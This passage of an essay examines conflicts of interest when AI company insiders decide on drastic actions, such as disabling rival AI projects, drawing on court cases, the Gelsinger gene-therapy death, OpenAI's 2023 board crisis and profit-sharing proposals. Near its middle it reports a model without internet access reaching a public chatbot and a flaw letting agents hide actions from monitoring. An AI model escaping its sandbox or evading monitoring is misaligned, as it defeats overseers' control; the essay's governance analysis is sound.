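Disabling every rival would triple the value of the invented company, from $800 billion to $2.4 trillion. The seven decision-makers' own shares account for about $65 billion of that $1.6 trillion gain, or 4%. If all seven sold beforehand, the buyers would get the $65 billion, and the company's value would still rise by $1.6 trillion.

Suppose the company also replaces its chief executive with an outsider who owns no shares and earns a fixed salary. The newcomer has nothing to divest but still has reasons to favour the attack, and a blind trust can't remove them. If the rival's system proves both safe and better, the share price might halve, and chief executives often lose their jobs after a fall like that. If the attack succeeds, the newcomer runs the only frontier AI company in the world.

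The newcomer also has to work with people who do own shares. If 4,000 employees together own 10% of the company, they have an average of $20 million each, and the attack would bring them another $40 million each. A chief executive who refused would have to tell them why they weren't getting the money, and then rely on them to keep the company running.

People can feel this pressure without being greedy. Many at the company may believe that it has to survive because it is more careful than its rivals. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who runs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, described Silicon Valley as a bubble whose members "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity". They may be right, but people who think this way are unlikely to notice a conflict, since the company's success and the public's good look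 the same to them.

Directors may also feel loyal to whoever appointed them. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of the company's seven directors. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could either preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Those doubts could arise without any pressure from the founders if they had picked trustees who already agreed with them.

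Recusal doesn't remove these interests from the decision, because a colleague then makes it. If the newcomer stepped aside, the finance chief, who has $150 million in shares and the same 4,000 employees to face, might take over. The professor has much less at stake but would get nearly all the facts from people with a lot at stake.

Even a director who felt none of these pressures might have a legal duty to put shareholders' financial interests first. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told ABC News that Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so far above the valuation by the board's advisers that the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it. In his view, this would have been true even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum. A director who owned no Twitter shares would have had the same duty. A public benefit corporation's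 board has more freedom to refuse such an offer, but it still has to weigh the shareholders' interests.

### Laws that look beyond the individual

Some rules already address the bias that can come from money a person will never receive. Section 208 of the United States Code, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), treats the financial interests of a federal official's outside employer as the official's own.

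If the same test applied to the newcomer, the company's $1.6 trillion gain would count as the newcomer's own interest. Selling shares wouldn't help, because the newcomer has none. Nobody could honestly grant a waiver for an interest of that size. The newcomer could pass the test only by leaving the company, and then could no longer make its decisions.

Congress wrote this clause for officials who also serve an outside organisation. It would be absurd as a general rule for business, because the chief executive of a car company is supposed to set prices in the company's interest. The clause makes more sense when a person owes impartial judgment to outsiders, as someone would when deciding whether to disable every rival AI project.

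The U.S. Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a village mayor in *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972). Ohio let mayors try traffic cases, and the mayor of Monroeville fined a motorist named Ward $50 for each of two offences. None of the money went to the mayor, but he was responsible for the village's finances, and fines and fees from his court made up between 37% and 51% of the village's revenue each year from 1964 to 1968.

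In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the Court had overturned convictions by a mayor who personally received $696.35 from the fees and costs he imposed. It asked whether such an arrangement might tempt an ordinary person, acting as judge, to convict without enough proof. In *Ward* the Court decided that a village's need for money could create the same temptation, and it didn't require proof that the village's mayor had given in.

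Other officials in Monroeville besides the mayor also looked after the village's income. When a state law threatened to shrink the mayors' courts, the village hired management consultants to study the likely loss. The police chief, whom the mayor had appointed, testified that he charged suspects under village ordinances instead of state law whenever he had the choice. Fines under the ordinances went to the village, while fines in state cases went to the county. So even an impartial judge would have received cases that the police had selected to suit the village. Staff at an AI company can have a similar influence by choosing which tests to run and which results to report.

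The village argued that a convicted motorist could get a new trial in a county court. The Supreme Court replied that people are entitled to a neutral judge from the start. Neutrality from the start matters even more for a decisive action, because no appeal could undo a catastrophe.

Two of the nine justices dissented. They were unwilling to assume that mayors in Ohio, or similar officials in 16 other states, would break their oaths for money they would never receive, and they preferred to judge each case separately. Judging case by case is reasonable if bias leaves evidence, but bias probably wouldn't leave any when estimates are as uncertain as 2% to 40%.

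A looser connection to an organisation's money may be harmless. In *Dugan v. Ohio* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a conviction by the mayor of Xenia, who had fined a man $1,000 for possessing alcohol during Prohibition. Half of such fines went to the city, but the mayor earned the same salary whether he convicted or acquitted. He held one of five seats on the commission that governed the city, and a city manager did most of the executive work. The Court called his connection to the city's finances "remote".

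These cases concern the constitutional right to a fair trial, so they don't bind AI companies. But they suggest looking at how much of the organisation's money depends on the decision and how much responsibility the decision-maker has for its finances. A chief executive without shares is in much the same position as the mayor of Monroeville. The professor, who has a fixed fee, one vote in seven and no part in running the company, is closer to the mayor of Xenia.

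Lawyers' ethics rules can disqualify a whole organisation because of one member. New Hampshire Courts' *Rule 1.10. Imputation of Conflicts of Interest* generally bars every lawyer in a firm from taking a case that any one of them would have to refuse because of duties to another client. If one partner represents a company in a dispute, no colleague can represent its opponent. The North Dakota Courts' commentary treats a firm as "essentially one lawyer" for the purpose of loyalty to clients.

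The rule makes an exception for a personal interest that is unlikely to affect the lawyer's colleagues. For example, a lawyer whose political beliefs prevent them from representing a client can usually pass the case to someone else in the firm. But if a lawyer owns the opposing company, and colleagues would hold back out of loyalty, the whole firm has to decline. A founder who leaves a decision to subordinates is like the lawyer who owns the opposing company, because the subordinates know how much money the founder would lose from an unfavourable decision.

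Clients can usually waive the lawyers' rule, and a client whom one firm turns away can hire another. The public can do neither when an AI company makes a decision that affects everyone.

### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Medical ethicists call this problem an institutional conflict of interest, meaning that an organisation's own interests could distort decisions made on its behalf. One of the best-known examples involves Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona who joined a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. He had a mild form of an inherited disorder that makes it hard for the liver to process ammonia, and diet and drugs generally kept it under control. The trial was testing safety, so he did not expect to benefit. On 13 September the researchers infused a modified virus into his liver. He had a severe immune reaction and died four days later.

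James Wilson, who sponsored the trial, ran the university's Institute for Human Gene Therapy and was a founder of Genovo, a company with the rights to market his discoveries. According to Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case*, Wilson and his immediate family owned 30% of Genovo and the university owned 3.2%. Genovo also provided a substantial part of the institute's budget, more than $4 million a year.

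Four years earlier, in 1995, the university's conflict of interest committee had asked how Wilson could be impartial about research in which he had a financial interest. A draft of the minutes also included the question of how Wilson and the university could avoid liability if a patient died, but the final version left it out. The committee let Wilson keep his shares but recommended that they carry no votes and that he stay off Genovo's scientific advisory board.

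Both measures limited Wilson's control over Genovo, but they did not affect the university's shares or the institute's dependence on Genovo's money. Those would have remained even if Wilson had sold his entire stake. He was also partly recused, since the university said that he took no part in recruiting or treating patients. But he helped to design the trial and analyse its results, and the lead investigator was another Penn employee.

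The patients' consent form included one sentence disclosing that Wilson, Genovo and the university had a financial interest in a successful outcome. It didn't include the size of those interests, and a patient could hardly have judged how they might affect the trial's safety.

An outside federal advisory committee had also approved the plan, by 12 votes to 1 with 4 abstentions, after some members questioned whether it was safe to infuse the virus directly into the liver's blood supply. The researchers agreed to use the general bloodstream instead. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later asked them to go back to the liver, but nobody informed the committee, so Gelsinger received a version of the experiment that it had not approved.

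It isn't clear that money contributed to Gelsinger's death. Alan Milstein, the Gelsinger family's lawyer, argued that heavy investment in the technology had blinded Wilson and the university to warning signs, according to McKinney and Korn's *Should an Institution That Has Commercial Rights in a New Drug* (2005). But scientists can also be too optimistic about a treatment they own no part of. The FDA cited six violations of federal regulations when it moved to bar Wilson from this kind of research. In 2005 the university paid $517,496 to settle government allegations of false statements, and a children's hospital that had worked on the trial paid $514,622, the Penn Almanac reported. The two institutions did not admit the allegations and maintained that their conduct had been lawful and appropriate, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Penn Pays to Settle Civil Suit in Gelsinger Case*.

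The family's own lawsuit also ended in a settlement, so it did not resolve whether people in authority who know about a conflict have a legal duty to stop the research. *Legal liabilities in research* identifies this as one of the issues a trial would have raised.

### What medicine recommends

*Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (Institute of Medicine, 2009) gives the best explanation of why institutional conflicts of interest are hard to manage. A dean or committee reviewing a researcher's conflict usually has nothing to gain, but when the university itself has the conflict, the reviewers' own reputations and jobs may depend on its finances. They can also tell themselves that they are serving the institution rather than themselves. Often they are right, since royalties and investment returns do pay for research and patient care. The Institute of Medicine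 thought institutions may fail to examine serious conflicts because this justification is so plausible.

The justification is just as plausible at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose charitable arms own shares in them. A foundation director who owns no shares could sincerely favour a risky release because of the good the money would do.

The Institute of Medicine accepted that nobody inside an institution is entirely free of its conflicts. It chose the governing board as the best available reviewer because trustees are further from the daily pressure to raise money. It recommended that each board set up a standing committee on the institution's own conflicts, separate from the one that reviews individuals. No member should have a relevant conflict, at least one should come from outside the institution and have some expertise, and the committee should publish an annual report. The Institute of Medicine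 also wanted the National Institutes of Health to require the institutions it funds to report their conflicts and their responses to them.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee partly resembles this design and has a stronger power, a veto, but it publishes no such report. An annual report listing each delay the committee requested and the reason for it would let outsiders see whether the committee ever costs the company money.

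Two associations of American universities and medical schools had proposed a stricter rule in 2008. An institution with a financial stake in a study on human subjects should presume that it may not carry it out, unless it can make a compelling case for an exception. In the debate with Korn, McKinney would let the institution go ahead if an external board approved the trial. Under the University of Rochester's policy, an exception is more likely if the institution has only a small part in the study or has essential expertise that is hard to find elsewhere.

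Under a similar presumption, an AI company could not choose a decisive action that enriched it unless it could show someone outside the company that nobody else was able to decide. The rule of necessity makes the same kind of exception for a conflicted judge, who may hear a case when no other judge is available. This standard would be far more demanding than anything in Delaware law.

Medical institutions have been slow to adopt the recommended policies on their own financial interests. In a survey cited by the Institute of Medicine, 38% of those that responded had one. *Institutional conflicts of interest in health-related research* (Haarmann, Kugler and colleagues, 2026) cites a later survey, from 2014, that found such policies at only 28 of the top 100 American research institutions. The paper reviews 48 publications, and most of the empirical ones only describe cases. There is still little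 evidence on which remedies work.

One of those cases shows the risk of relying on insiders to raise the alarm. Nancy Olivieri led a drug trial in Toronto in which the company Apotex had a stake, and she tried to warn people about a serious risk. According to Haarmann and colleagues, the University of Toronto removed her from her position while it was counting on Apotex to help pay for a new medical centre.

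### OpenAI in November 2023

Among AI companies, OpenAI's boardroom crisis is the closest thing to a test of the argument. On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Three were outside directors with no equity in the company, and the fourth, Ilya Sutskever, was its chief scientist.

The reaction came from those who did have a financial interest. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, according to PYMNTS's *Humanity-First Corporate Structures Highlight AI's Growing Mind-Body Problem*. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. The dismissal also put at risk a planned sale of employees' shares that would have valued OpenAI at about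 $86 billion. Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

*Artificial Intelligence*, published in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2025, attributes Sam Altman's return to OpenAI to "an irreplaceable labor force" and Microsoft's power as an investor and supplier. It suggests that OpenAI may already have drifted far from its original commitments. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call it "amoral drift" when market pressure and weak legal safeguards slowly erode a company's social mission.

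But employees may have had reasons besides money to sign the letter. Many were loyal to Altman, and some probably feared that the company would collapse. The board had barely explained its decision, so even an employee with no shares might have thought it reckless. If the directors had published convincing evidence against Altman, more of the staff might have supported them.

It is also unclear whether the dismissal had much to do with safety. Fan and Nguyen trace the crisis partly to OpenAI's structure. A nonprofit controlled the business because of concerns about AI safety, and they say this arrangement led to friction on the board. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the events and attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety. It also concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The review doesn't settle the matter, because the directors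 who took over commissioned it and OpenAI published only a summary. If it is right, we can learn little from the crisis about how that board would have judged a dangerous model.

In one respect, the episode counts against the argument. The three outside directors had no shares, which may well have helped them judge independently, and they were willing to do something that could have cost the company most of its value. But they could not make the decision last, because the employees could leave and take much of that value with them. No conflict of interest rule for directors would have changed that.

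The OpenAI Foundation can still appoint and remove every director of the company, but it can't stop employees from leaving, and they now have even more money at stake.

### Three structures and one market

If the pressure comes from the organisation's need for money, companies with different legal structures should behave similarly. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compared Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and found roughly this pattern. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is an ordinary corporation. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, later capped its investors' profits and is now a public benefit corporation. Anthropic combines a public benefit corporation with its Long-Term Benefit Trust. All three say they want to benefit humanity, but Lévesque concludes that they all end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest".

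On this account, the remedies fail because frontier AI requires enormous amounts of capital. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A company that needs outside money to train its next model can't ignore the people who provide it, whoever sits on its board.

Three companies are a small sample, and they differ in much more than their legal structure, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a trust or a benefit corporation. The word "any" is also too strong. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's delay in training its next model both probably cost money. Lévesque could reply that neither decision threatened the company's survival, and that only a much more costly one would show whether a structure works.

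In *Coming Soon* (2026), the announcement of the report, Lévesque predicts that stock market listings will further weaken the incentive to put the mission first. Listings also give outsiders new options, because listed companies have to disclose more and shareholders can campaign for changes. The disclosure is probably more useful than the campaigns, since most shareholders gain from a profitable release. A pension fund that owns shares in every industry might object to a model that could damage its other holdings, but only if it knew about the danger.

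Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen anything in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly gives the board the final say on releasing a powerful but dangerous model. If managers make that decision, the trustees' independence matters less than it seems to, because they can influence it only through their choice of directors.

### Where the argument is weaker

The argument applies mainly when the company profits from the action. As the earlier comparison of gains and losses showed, a company that pauses its own training loses by it. If the seven executives and directors chose to delete their most valuable model, nobody would suspect them of doing it for the money, and it would hardly matter that their replacements shared the company's interests. Outside checks are therefore most important when the company would profit from what it wants to do.

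A company's refusal to pause still needs scrutiny, because that decision serves the company's interest. Kreps told ABC News that "the real test emerges if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". She expects competition, including from open Chinese models with fewer restrictions, to put pressure on American companies' safeguards.

Personal remedies can work well when the organisation's interest opposes the individual's. Altman would have gained if OpenAI had paid too much for a stake in Helion, the fusion company he partly owns, but OpenAI would have lost. His colleagues therefore had a financial reason to scrutinise the deal, and they turned it down. Recusal was designed for such conflicts, where the people who remain want to protect the organisation from the person who steps aside.

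The size of the organisation's gain matters too. The mayor's court in Monroeville brought in about 42% of the village's revenue over five years. In the invented company, disabling every rival would add 200% to the company's value and releasing the risky model would add 5%. A minor software update might add almost nothing, and an employee's interest in it is about as remote as the mayor of Xenia's interest in a single fine. A rule that treated every employee as conflicted about every decision would make it impossible to run the company.

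Governments have institutional interests too. Monroeville's government protected its income as carefully as a company would. An agency that supervises AI might want a larger budget or more authority, and a defence ministry might be pleased to see foreign projects disabled. Officials' careers sometimes depend on such decisions, but their salaries rarely do, so the temptation is weaker than it is for employees with shares.

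Some people now propose that the American government take equity stakes in AI companies, which the Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (2026) calls fundamentally unworkable. If the government owned 10% of the hypothetical company, it would gain $160 billion from the attack on the company's rivals, more than three times as much as the chief executive. An official could truthfully say that the money would pay for hospitals or lower taxes, just as a university administrator can truthfully say that royalties pay for research.

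## Who could decide if everyone inside the company has a stake?

If the whole company profits from an action, replacing one insider with another does little to reduce the conflict of interest. The insiders could decide anyway, refrain from acting, or hand the decision to someone outside. They could also keep the decision but change who profits, either by having the company give up its gain or by spreading its shares so widely that the public gains too. Each option would change what happens in the invented case of the seven executives and directors.

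### Let the insiders decide

Courts face a similar problem when every judge who could hear a case has an interest in it. The rule of necessity then lets one of them decide anyway.

A leading American example concerns judges' pay. In each of the four years from 1976, Congress blocked or reduced a cost-of-living raise for senior federal officials, including judges. A group of district judges sued because the Constitution bars Congress from reducing a federal judge's pay while the judge is in office. Federal law requires judges to withdraw from cases in which they have a financial interest, but every judge who could have heard this case had one.

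The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Will* (1980) held that federal judges could hear a case about their own pay. Withdrawal makes sense when another judge can take over, but here it would have left the parties without a court. The justices then ruled for the judges on two of the four years in dispute, because the raises had already taken effect when Congress acted, so the laws unconstitutionally cut the judges' pay. The judges lost on the other two years, when Congress acted before the raises took effect. One of the raises they lost was 7.1%, worth about $3,900 a year to a district judge.

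The split result suggests that the justices weren't simply ruling in their own favor, although nobody can know what a neutral court would have done. The process also had some safeguards. A newly appointed judge who wasn't among those claiming the money heard the first lawsuit, and the Supreme Court published its reasons. In a later dispute over judges' pay, both sides accepted that the rule allowed the justices to take part. Seth Waxman's *Reply Brief for the United States* made the argument for the government, which opposed the judges' claim.

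The seven would find it hard to meet the same conditions. Anyone could read the pay laws and see that they affected every federal judge. But the claim that no government could act in time is only the seven's opinion, and it suits them financially. Governments sometimes act fast. For example, in June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to disable its newest models over security concerns, according to The State of AI's *Sam Altman's $42 Billion Offer to Make Washington Stop Asking Questions* (2026). A board could also create the necessity by telling nobody until the fifth day.

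The rule also lets a conflicted person use only the powers they already have. A judge has authority over the case, and the parties have a right to a ruling. The seven have no authority over other companies' computers, so the rule couldn't make their attack lawful. The rule fits decisions that only the company can make, such as whether to delete its own model. Even then, the company should do as courts do and choose the least conflicted person available, who here is the professor, and publish the reasons.

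### Refrain

The insiders could instead treat the conflict as a reason not to act. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, describes how this works for fiduciaries, such as trustees, who must act for someone else's benefit. A fiduciary must eliminate a conflict if they can. If they can't, they must neutralise it so that it doesn't shape their judgment, and if that fails, they must stop the activity. These duties apply whether or not anyone is harmed. A trustee who puts the trust's money into her own venture breaks her duty even if the venture succeeds.

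Lange applies this to companies that make AI assistants, which may profit from keeping users engaged even when that is bad for the users. To neutralise the conflict, a company could separate the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the training, and record its reasons so that independent reviewers can examine them.

Applying the same steps to a decisive action goes beyond Lange's argument. In that argument, the duty arises because a developer has undertaken to act for a user, who then relies on it. A company's promise to benefit humanity looks a bit like such an undertaking, but most of humanity has never dealt with the company. People's interests also conflict, and Lange leaves open what a developer should do when even two users' interests do.

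Still, the three steps give the seven a clear answer. They can't sell their shares in five days. They could leave the decision to the professor, but the professor would depend on staff who own shares. So they shouldn't attack. This is probably right if the true risk from the rival's system is near 2%, because an illegal attack might also provoke retaliation. The company could still warn the rival and several governments and show them its evidence.

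The rule's weakness is that it treats stopping as safe. When a trustee passes up a good investment, the beneficiaries lose some money. But if the seven hold back, the warnings fail and the 40% estimate is right, there is still a 40% chance of a worldwide catastrophe. The rule also covers much more than the attack. A frontier company profits from training more powerful models, so if it can't neutralise that interest, a strict reading of the rule would require it to stop training them.

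OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026 for security reasons. The first pause followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. TechSpot reported that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer, as did many research tasks that let models run code or use the internet. Fortune (2026) reported in August that other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI said the new safeguards would add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of its training.

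On 20 September another OpenAI model, which wasn't supposed to have internet access, found a way to send queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models. An OpenAI employee quoted by Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, said that "all inference" for the most capable ones had stopped too, meaning nobody was running them even for tests. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training restarted on 1 October.

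These pauses show that a frontier company can stop some of its most valuable work at short notice. But both were brief, and OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to restart, while it was losing time to its rivals. The pauses may also have helped its reputation. Anthropic paused some training too, and Fortune (2026) noted in September that both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public and seemed to be competing to look attentive to safety.

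### Hand the decision to outsiders

In a letter dated 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI to continue its pause until independent oversight was in place, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*. The letter described a pause in training, testing and tool use for OpenAI's most capable models. But OpenAI had announced six days earlier that training had resumed on 1 October, so at least that part of the pause had ended four weeks before the letter.

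The mistake shows how little outsiders know. In August The Next Web counted five letters from members of Congress about recent AI incidents, but no hearing, subpoena or new rule. It noted that every fact Congress was asking about had come from the companies' own blog posts. Insiders who could tell outsiders more may be afraid to. The October letter also protested OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers, reportedly after the company found disappearing messages in their chats with a researcher at an outside safety group. OpenAI says the researchers broke its rules on sensitive information, and they say they never shared anything confidential.

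The White House's Accord on Super Intelligence is a more formal arrangement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe it as a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported that dates in January for control standards and board reviews will follow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

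Because the accord is voluntary, the auditors' independence depends on what the companies and the White House agree to. The accountants who audit a listed company's finances face much firmer rules, which Congress tightened in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal. They may not own shares in the client, accept a fee that depends on the result or keep the client's books. The partner in charge must hand over the audit after five years, and a committee of independent directors, rather than the executives under scrutiny, hires the firm.

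AI auditors need at least these rules, and probably stricter ones. Financial auditors are still paid by their clients, so they have a reason to keep those clients happy. That reason is stronger in a market with six main customers, where losing one could cost a firm a sixth of its business. It would be better for all six to pay into a common fund, and for a public body to choose the auditors and pay them from it.

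Outside reviewers can find serious problems even without such protections. Reuters reported that the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One vulnerability could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it uses, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this.

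A company that allows a review voluntarily can refuse the next one. The Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal has a bill that would make outside audits mandatory. He has accused OpenAI of taking steps to limit independent accountability (Blumenthal, 2026). The White House is considering making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

Even a fully independent auditor wouldn't decide whether the seven should release a model or attack a rival, because an audit tests whether a company's controls work. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee have more power, but each is part of its company's structure. A government is the obvious outsider with the authority to decide.

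On the first day, the seven could send a government the evidence behind both the 2% and the 40% estimates. If the rival is in that government's country, the government could inspect the rival's system or order a halt, which the company can't lawfully do. If the rival is abroad, the government could contact its counterpart there, though five days is very little time for diplomacy. Telling the government is also risky, because officials would learn that a system exists that could shut down every AI project in hostile countries, and they might want to use it for reasons unrelated to the 40% estimate.

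### When the government owns shares

Handing the decision to a government helps less if the government also stands to profit. Individual officials can have a financial interest, as David Sacks's waivers showed, and in 2026 OpenAI proposed giving the state one too. Altman has suggested that the American government take a 5% stake in OpenAI through a public fund, which could pay returns directly to citizens, as Alaska's oil fund does. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the plan is preliminary and would probably need approval from Congress. The State of AI, relaying a *Financial Times* report, says that every leading American developer would contribute the same share. OpenAI's 5% would be worth about $42.6 billion at its valuation of $852 billion.

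The State of AI objects that a stake in OpenAI would make the government its regulator, customer and part-owner at once. A good regulator has to be willing to destroy a company's value, for example by delaying a model, whereas an owner wants to protect that value. The State of AI expects oversight to weaken gradually, as officials interpret a threshold generously or shorten a review without anyone ordering them to. It suggests windfall taxes, levies on computing power or a public fund that invests across the whole market instead.

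The danger is real, but a 5% stake would probably add little to it at first. The $42.6 billion is less than 1% of what the federal government collects in a year, a far smaller share than Monroeville got from its mayor's court. If the fund paid out 4% annually, OpenAI's shares would bring each American about $5 a year. The federal government also taxes corporate profits at 21%, so if OpenAI becomes very profitable, that tax will give the Treasury a larger interest in its success than a 5% stake would. A windfall tax would increase that interest.

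But once shares are listed, everyone can see their price every day, and citizens who received a dividend might blame the regulator when the price fell. The government's stake could also grow to ten times what it would be under Altman's plan if Congress adopted Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a one-time 50% tax on AI companies' stock, paid into a public fund. Any such fund should at least be separate from the agency that regulates AI, with no votes at the companies and no say in the agency's decisions.

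In the invented case, a government with a stake in every AI company would have much the same incentives as an index investor. It would have less to gain from the attack than if it owned shares only in the attacker, but more reason to resist an industry-wide pause.

### Take away the profit

Another approach leaves the decision with the company but keeps it from profiting. The American chemical company DuPont agreed to something like this in 1942, when the US Army asked it to design, build and run the plants that would make plutonium for the atomic bomb. DuPont had earned large profits from explosives in the First World War, and in the 1930s critics had called arms makers like it "merchants of death". For the plutonium work, it asked only for its costs and a fee of one dollar, and gave up any resulting patents. The government agreed to cover its losses.

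The fee gave DuPont no financial reason to prolong the work or exaggerate the need for it. But the government decided to build the bomb, and DuPont only carried out part of the plan. The example therefore shows that a company will sometimes do dangerous and important work without profit, but not how well DuPont would have judged whether to build the bomb. DuPont also had income from other businesses, which an AI company may not have.

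More recently, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to donate a large part of any extreme profits they make from AI. "Extreme" could mean annual profits above 1% of the world's economic output, a threshold of roughly $1.2 trillion today. A company might sign because the promise earns goodwill and, since such profits seem unlikely, costs little today. The main aim is to share the benefits of AI, but the clause would also reduce what insiders could gain from a decisive action.

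In the invented case, it would take nothing. A successful attack would make the company worth $2.4 trillion. If investors valued it at 25 times its annual profit, that profit would be $96 billion, less than a tenth of the threshold.

A clause meant to remove the conflict would need to apply to the action itself. Long before any emergency, the company could give an independent fund the right to everything it gains from stopping its rivals. In the invented case, the fund would then receive all value above $800 billion. The table shows what this would do to the chief executive's stake of $24 billion:

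| Arrangement | The attack succeeds | No attack, and the rival's system proves safe and better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No clause | Gains $48 billion | Loses $12 billion |
| The fund takes the gain | No change | Loses $12 billion |
| The fund takes the gain, and a guarantor covers losses to the rival | No change | No change |

Removing only the gain leaves the chief executive with a $12 billion reason to attack, because the attack would also prevent the loss. DuPont's arrangement addressed both gain and loss, since the government limited its fee and covered its losses. But the invented company's shareholders could lose $400 billion to a better rival, and only a government could guarantee that much. The government would probably not do so without knowing what the guarantee was for, and once it knew, it could make the decision itself.

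Someone would also have to enforce the clause. A company that had just shut down every other AI project might be powerful enough to ignore the fund's lawyers. And its founders would keep the power of owning the only frontier system, which could matter more to them than the money.

### Spread the profit

A company could bring its interest closer to the public's by sharing its profit very widely instead of removing it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI while people and governments all over the world buy their shares. Governments would set the safety rules and could block a dangerous product, but would promise not to seize the companies. Foreign states, including rivals of the United States, could invest, with each country perhaps limited to 20%. Charities that serve all of humanity would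 ideally own a significant part.

Bostrom, whose main concern isn't conflicts of interest, thinks property law is sturdier than a new institution invented for AI, and that powerful people would defend a system in which they owned a share. A rival country that could invest in the leading company might feel less pressure to race against it. He also argues that the model is realistic because it is already fairly close to how the industry works.

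Most people can't afford many shares, and Bostrom concedes that people in poorer countries would have very little influence. But he compares this with a project owned by the American government, which would leave out nearly everyone else, since Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. On the Gini index, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything, he puts global share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92 and a nationalised American project at 0.96. Governments and charities could also buy shares on behalf of the poor.

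His comparison may well be right, but unequal ownership still leaves most of the conflict in place. The risky model described earlier would bring the invented company's shareholders $23 billion on average and cost everyone else $63 billion. Its release would raise the value of each shareholder's stake by about 2.9% on average. If the harm fell equally on 8.2 billion people, it would cost each of them about $7.70, so anyone with more than about $270 of the company's shares would profit from the release. Those people would probably own nearly all the shares, so a shareholder vote would probably approve it.

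Spreading the shares would work better if everyone owned the same amount. Each person would then have about $98 in shares and lose money on average from the release. But governments or charities would have to hold most of those shares for people who couldn't buy their own, and whoever voted those shares would have a great deal of power.

Worldwide ownership would change less for the seven than it seems to. The chief executive would gain just as much from the attack, whoever owned the rest of the company. Foreign governments that held shares would profit too, so they might be slower to retaliate, which would make the attack safer for the company. In a version of Bostrom's model with a single leading company, governments might even hinder its competitors and let it buy them, so it could lawfully end up without rivals. Bostrom doesn't say whether one company would be better than several. Either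 way, the more governments invest, the harder it becomes to find a regulator anywhere that wouldn't lose money by blocking the company.
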